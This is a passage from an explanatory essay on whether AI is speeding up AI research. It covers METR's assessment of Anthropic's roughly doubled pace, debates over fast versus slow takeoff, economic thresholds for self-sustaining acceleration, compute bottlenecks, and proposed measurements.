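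Claude has also designed whole series of experiments. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, designing every experiment themselves. The problem was, roughly, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

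The comparison is uneven because the agents spent far more hours on the problem than two people can work in a week. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. A company's researchers must decide which questions are worth an experiment and whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

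These measures each cover only part of AI R&D. In the autumn of 2026, METR tried to estimate its overall pace at Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

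METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

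The case that the rate of progress has risen depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot test. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone would fit a single jump with Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. That explanation is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included.

An acceleration could also have causes other than AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, and the 80% is read simply as AI's share of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

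Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted material, and it still published a conclusion inconvenient for the company. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed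 the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has roughly doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Part of the progress comes from larger training runs, so better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast as before. Experiments also need computing power, so researchers must be working four to nine times as fast to achieve this. That figure rises to perhaps ten because faster researchers also use up the easy discoveries sooner.

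Cotra noted that this is close to the roughly 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. The agreement is weak support because developers judged their own speed so badly in METR's first trial. Kwa's formula gave only about a 2.8-fold speed-up, but it used code figures from the second quarter of 2026 and left out AI's help with work other than coding.

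## What such examples show about an intelligence explosion

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, Woodside was right in 2022 about the direction of change. He expected AI to take over AI development gradually, so that the change might feel sudden without being unprecedented, and he compared his short list to the start of an exponential. But gains can grow for a while and then level off. We can't infer an intelligence explosion from his examples without knowing how much each gain contributes to the next.

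### The takeoff dispute

In the comments on *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress*, one commenter thought the examples fitted a gradual takeoff well, with AI contributing 60% of the improvements to AI, then 90%, 98% and 99.5%, until people contribute nothing. Another, who was about half persuaded of a fast takeoff, replied that people who expect one were no more surprised by the examples than those who expect a gradual one.

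A further comment applied Bayes' rule, under which evidence favours whichever view made it more probable. The commenter argued that on the fast view, feedback should by now have led to either small gains or a sudden leap, while on the slow view it should have led only to small gains, so the absence of a leap favoured the slow view. The reply was that nobody on the fast side had expected such minor help to set off a leap by 2022. Someone then offered a weaker argument, that the fast side expects fewer useful gains before the leap, so each gain without one counts slightly against it. Even this was doubted, because the two sides disagree about how sharply progress will accelerate, not about how far it will have come by a given date.

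Suppose the evidence of 2022 had a probability of 0.9 on the slow view and 0.8 on the fast view. A reader who began with even odds should then give the slow view a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If each of the catalogue's 39 entries were independent evidence of this strength, the figure would rise to 99%. But the entries are not independent, because anyone who expects one such tool, on either view, expects dozens more, so a longer list hardly changes the odds. A single observation with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 would move the reader from even odds to 75%, but such observations were scarce. One participant had spent about an hour with Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who expected a slower takeoff, trying to find something they disagreed about in the next five years, and had found it hard.

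### Feedback can be real and still fizzle

One commenter proposed calling the feedback of 2022 "subcritical", a term from nuclear physics. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, posted on LessWrong in December 2022, explains the comparison. The course of a chain reaction depends on how many further neutrons each neutron releases. The corresponding number for AI, k, is how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces.

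If each gain is 0.9 times the one before it (k = 0.9), a gain of one unit leads to further gains of 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on, and the whole series adds up to 10. Every round would qualify for Woodside's catalogue, even though the gains shrink toward zero. If k is 1.1, the gain after fifty rounds is 117 times the first. The existence of feedback shows only that k is greater than zero, while explosive growth requires k to be greater than one.

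The post also looked for evidence about k. Language models improve predictably with more data and computing power, but each further gain takes a larger increase than the last, which suggests a k below one for growth by scale alone. The pattern had also held over a huge range of model sizes, so a sudden change near human level seemed unlikely. For models that train on their own output, the author guessed, with 65% confidence, that returns would diminish, and the few rounds researchers have since measured are inconclusive. Evidence was thinnest on AI that designs better learning methods, because no such design was then in wide use. Code from AlphaEvolve has since been used in training Gemini, which narrows that gap.

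### A condition for self-sustaining acceleration

By 2026 economists had split k into parts that might be measurable. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because writers mean such different things by it. The meanings listed in a note that two of them wrote for METR include any feedback at all, full autonomy, and feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, which is how the researcher Nathan Lambert uses the term.

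Cunningham's team instead examined self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. Good thought full automation was sufficient for this, but it does not guarantee it, because progress slows even in a fully automated laboratory if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

Their model starts from algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less computing power to train a model to a given level. Three strengths matter, each expressed as the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%:

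- d, the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones
- u, the effect of better algorithms on AI capability
- v, the effect of AI capability on the discovery of new algorithms

Progress accelerates by itself when d + u × v > 1. If the sum is exactly one, the amount discovered each month doubles whenever efficiency doubles, so the percentage growth rate stays the same. In older industries, d alone is well below one, and steady growth has needed ever more researchers. AI adds the u × v term. The values below are invented, and only v differs between the columns.

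| | Weaker help from AI | Stronger help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, d | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Algorithms to capability, u | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Capability to discoveries, v | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| d + u × v | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Growth rate after efficiency doubles | 13% lower | 7% higher |

AI helps to improve AI in both columns, and either could have produced the papers in Woodside's catalogue.

AI progress may cross the threshold only temporarily. If AI improves only some parts of training, the other parts come to dominate the cost and progress stalls. Some parts also have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. The catalogue's adders also have a ceiling. Cunningham and his co-authors call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Progress might also accelerate only in work with easily checked results, such as coding and mathematics,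 while other abilities improve at the old rate.

### Nine per cent against fifteen

To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged it into three factors whose product must exceed one. The first is the return to research, which is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. They set it at 1 because both had roughly tripled each year. The second is the effect of better algorithms on capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. The index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold, and they assumed that an equal improvement in algorithms has the same effect. The third factor, the effect of capability on research, must then be greater than 1/6.5. This means that each extra point on the index, which is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, must make research at least 15% more productive.

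Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold. Growth of 15% per point would have compounded to a more than ninefold gain.

Each of these inputs is uncertain. The economists think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and it concerns a different model, Mythos Preview. A twofold gain would mean only 4% per point. But they also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7% and the conclusion reverses. The return has also been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average since early 2025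 probably understates the latest value. The two METR authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Whether computing power would stop it

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued for an explosion driven by software alone in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI can already do all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make the software efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same chips. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 50% more papers than the last, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the number of AI researchers in the model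 reaches infinity after eight months.

Which of the two happens depends on how many times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. Past data gave 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for chess programs. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software was 1 to 4, which they cut to 0.5 to 2 because fixed hardware would limit experiments. Cunningham's team call roughly the same quantity the return to research. Their threshold would be about 8% per point if the return were 2 and about 31% if it were 0.5, so the 9% they observed is above the threshold at one end of the disputed range and below it at the other. Even a fizzle with a value of 0.7 would improve software about 30-fold within a year if the first doubling took one month.

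*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. If they can do so easily, millions of AI researchers could keep progress going on fixed hardware, but otherwise most of them would be waiting for experiments to finish. Computing had become much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies had shifted towards it so heavily that the two inputs looked easy to substitute. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, where any value above one means the inputs are substitutes.

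But as the leading models grow, a realistic experiment also needs more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted nearly full-size experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10, in effect zero, which means no substitution. They did not know which calculation was right. They also had to estimate research computing for every company and year from one reported ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

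The disagreement is about whether small experiments are good enough. Eth and Davidson point out that efficient software reduces the computing power experiments need, and that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's second calculation, this reduction doesn't ease the computing constraint, because the same efficiency gains raise the standard for a leading model. Long training runs are another obstacle, but Eth and Davidson argue that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten them. For example, a 30-fold gain could produce a model ten times larger in a third of the time.

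Lambert's doubts, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, are about how research works in practice. AI agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Each added agent also helps less. A researcher can benefit greatly from directing three or four, but few people can usefully direct 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Managers will also still decide who gets the chips. Lambert therefore expects that, in hindsight, progress will look closer to a straight line than an exponential. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at the end, and Lambert's remark that "the bottom of every sigmoid feels like an exponential" could also serve as a reply to Woodside.

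Lambert recalls that automated model design drew excitement between 2017 and 2022 but never changed researchers' work. That is a fair reason for caution about the older entries in the catalogue, but it applies less to coding agents, which Lambert agrees are already transforming the job.

### Shortened forecasts

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely moved. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, at the time gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. This means an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human team without AI. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that such an AI would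 probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main reason. If METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the group's own scenario. That comparison depends on METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. As 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out, METR introduced that estimate with the words "We guess".

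A doubled pace is also a one-time increase. Progress would be self-sustaining only if the pace kept rising while staff and computing power stayed constant, and neither has stayed constant at Anthropic. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) independently arrives at a threshold of one and shows that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of having crossed it. Enough money and people can produce rapid progress below the threshold. Above it, the effect may at first be too slow to notice, because each improvement has to pass through a whole development cycle before it helps with the next. In Burtsev's model, several laboratories that learn from one another can cross the threshold together when none would alone.

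More data may not settle the disagreement over an intelligence explosion. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that CSET held in July 2025 with researchers from AI companies, universities and government. Some participants expected compounding growth and others an early plateau, and each group could explain away evidence against its view. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those expecting a plateau saw a limit to the models' intelligence, while those expecting growth blamed clumsy software that someone would soon fix. When AI took over more research tasks, the second group saw momentum, but the first replied that these were the tasks easiest to define and check, so AI was just getting closer to the next obstacle.

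The AI Futures forecasters changed their views substantially in response to new evidence. But they already leaned towards fast progress, and someone who shares Lambert's view can interpret the same doubling as the steep middle of a sigmoid.

### What would have to be measured

The workshop's participants still wanted better data, and two groups have since listed what to collect. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measurements for companies, governments and outside researchers. Cunningham and his co-authors ask for the numbers needed to check whether their condition holds. Several items on these lists would fill gaps in Woodside's catalogue.

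| Missing from the catalogue | Proposed measurement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gains | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed score | Chan and colleagues |
| Failures | Share of AI-produced code and analyses with defects | Chan and colleagues |
| Use in later systems | Share of a company's technical advances that AI produced | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Growth in AI's role | How researchers spend their time, and what companies spend on AI agents, staff and experiments | Both |
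| Whether a better model helps more | Randomised trials of how much extra capability adds to productivity | Cunningham and colleagues |

Some of these measurements would be easy to collect, because companies already know what they spend on computing and salaries. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting computing's share of the total, since a rising share could be a sign of automation. The share could equally rise because the company had bought more chips for ordinary training, so they recommend reading the measurements together. A falling number of researchers would be another sign of automation, but staff at the leading companies had been doubling or tripling each year.

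The information companies publish now is often not quite enough to be useful. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but Cunningham's team had no figure for the share itself. Growth from 0.01% to 1% would mean something very different from growth from 0.5% to 50%.

The last row of the table matters most for an intelligence explosion and is the hardest to fill. Most studies compare people with and without AI, but the condition depends on how much more people achieve with a slightly better model. The ideal experiment to address the dispute over computing power would give research teams random amounts of staff and chips, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest a cheap alternative, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the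 researchers, twice the computing power, and both.
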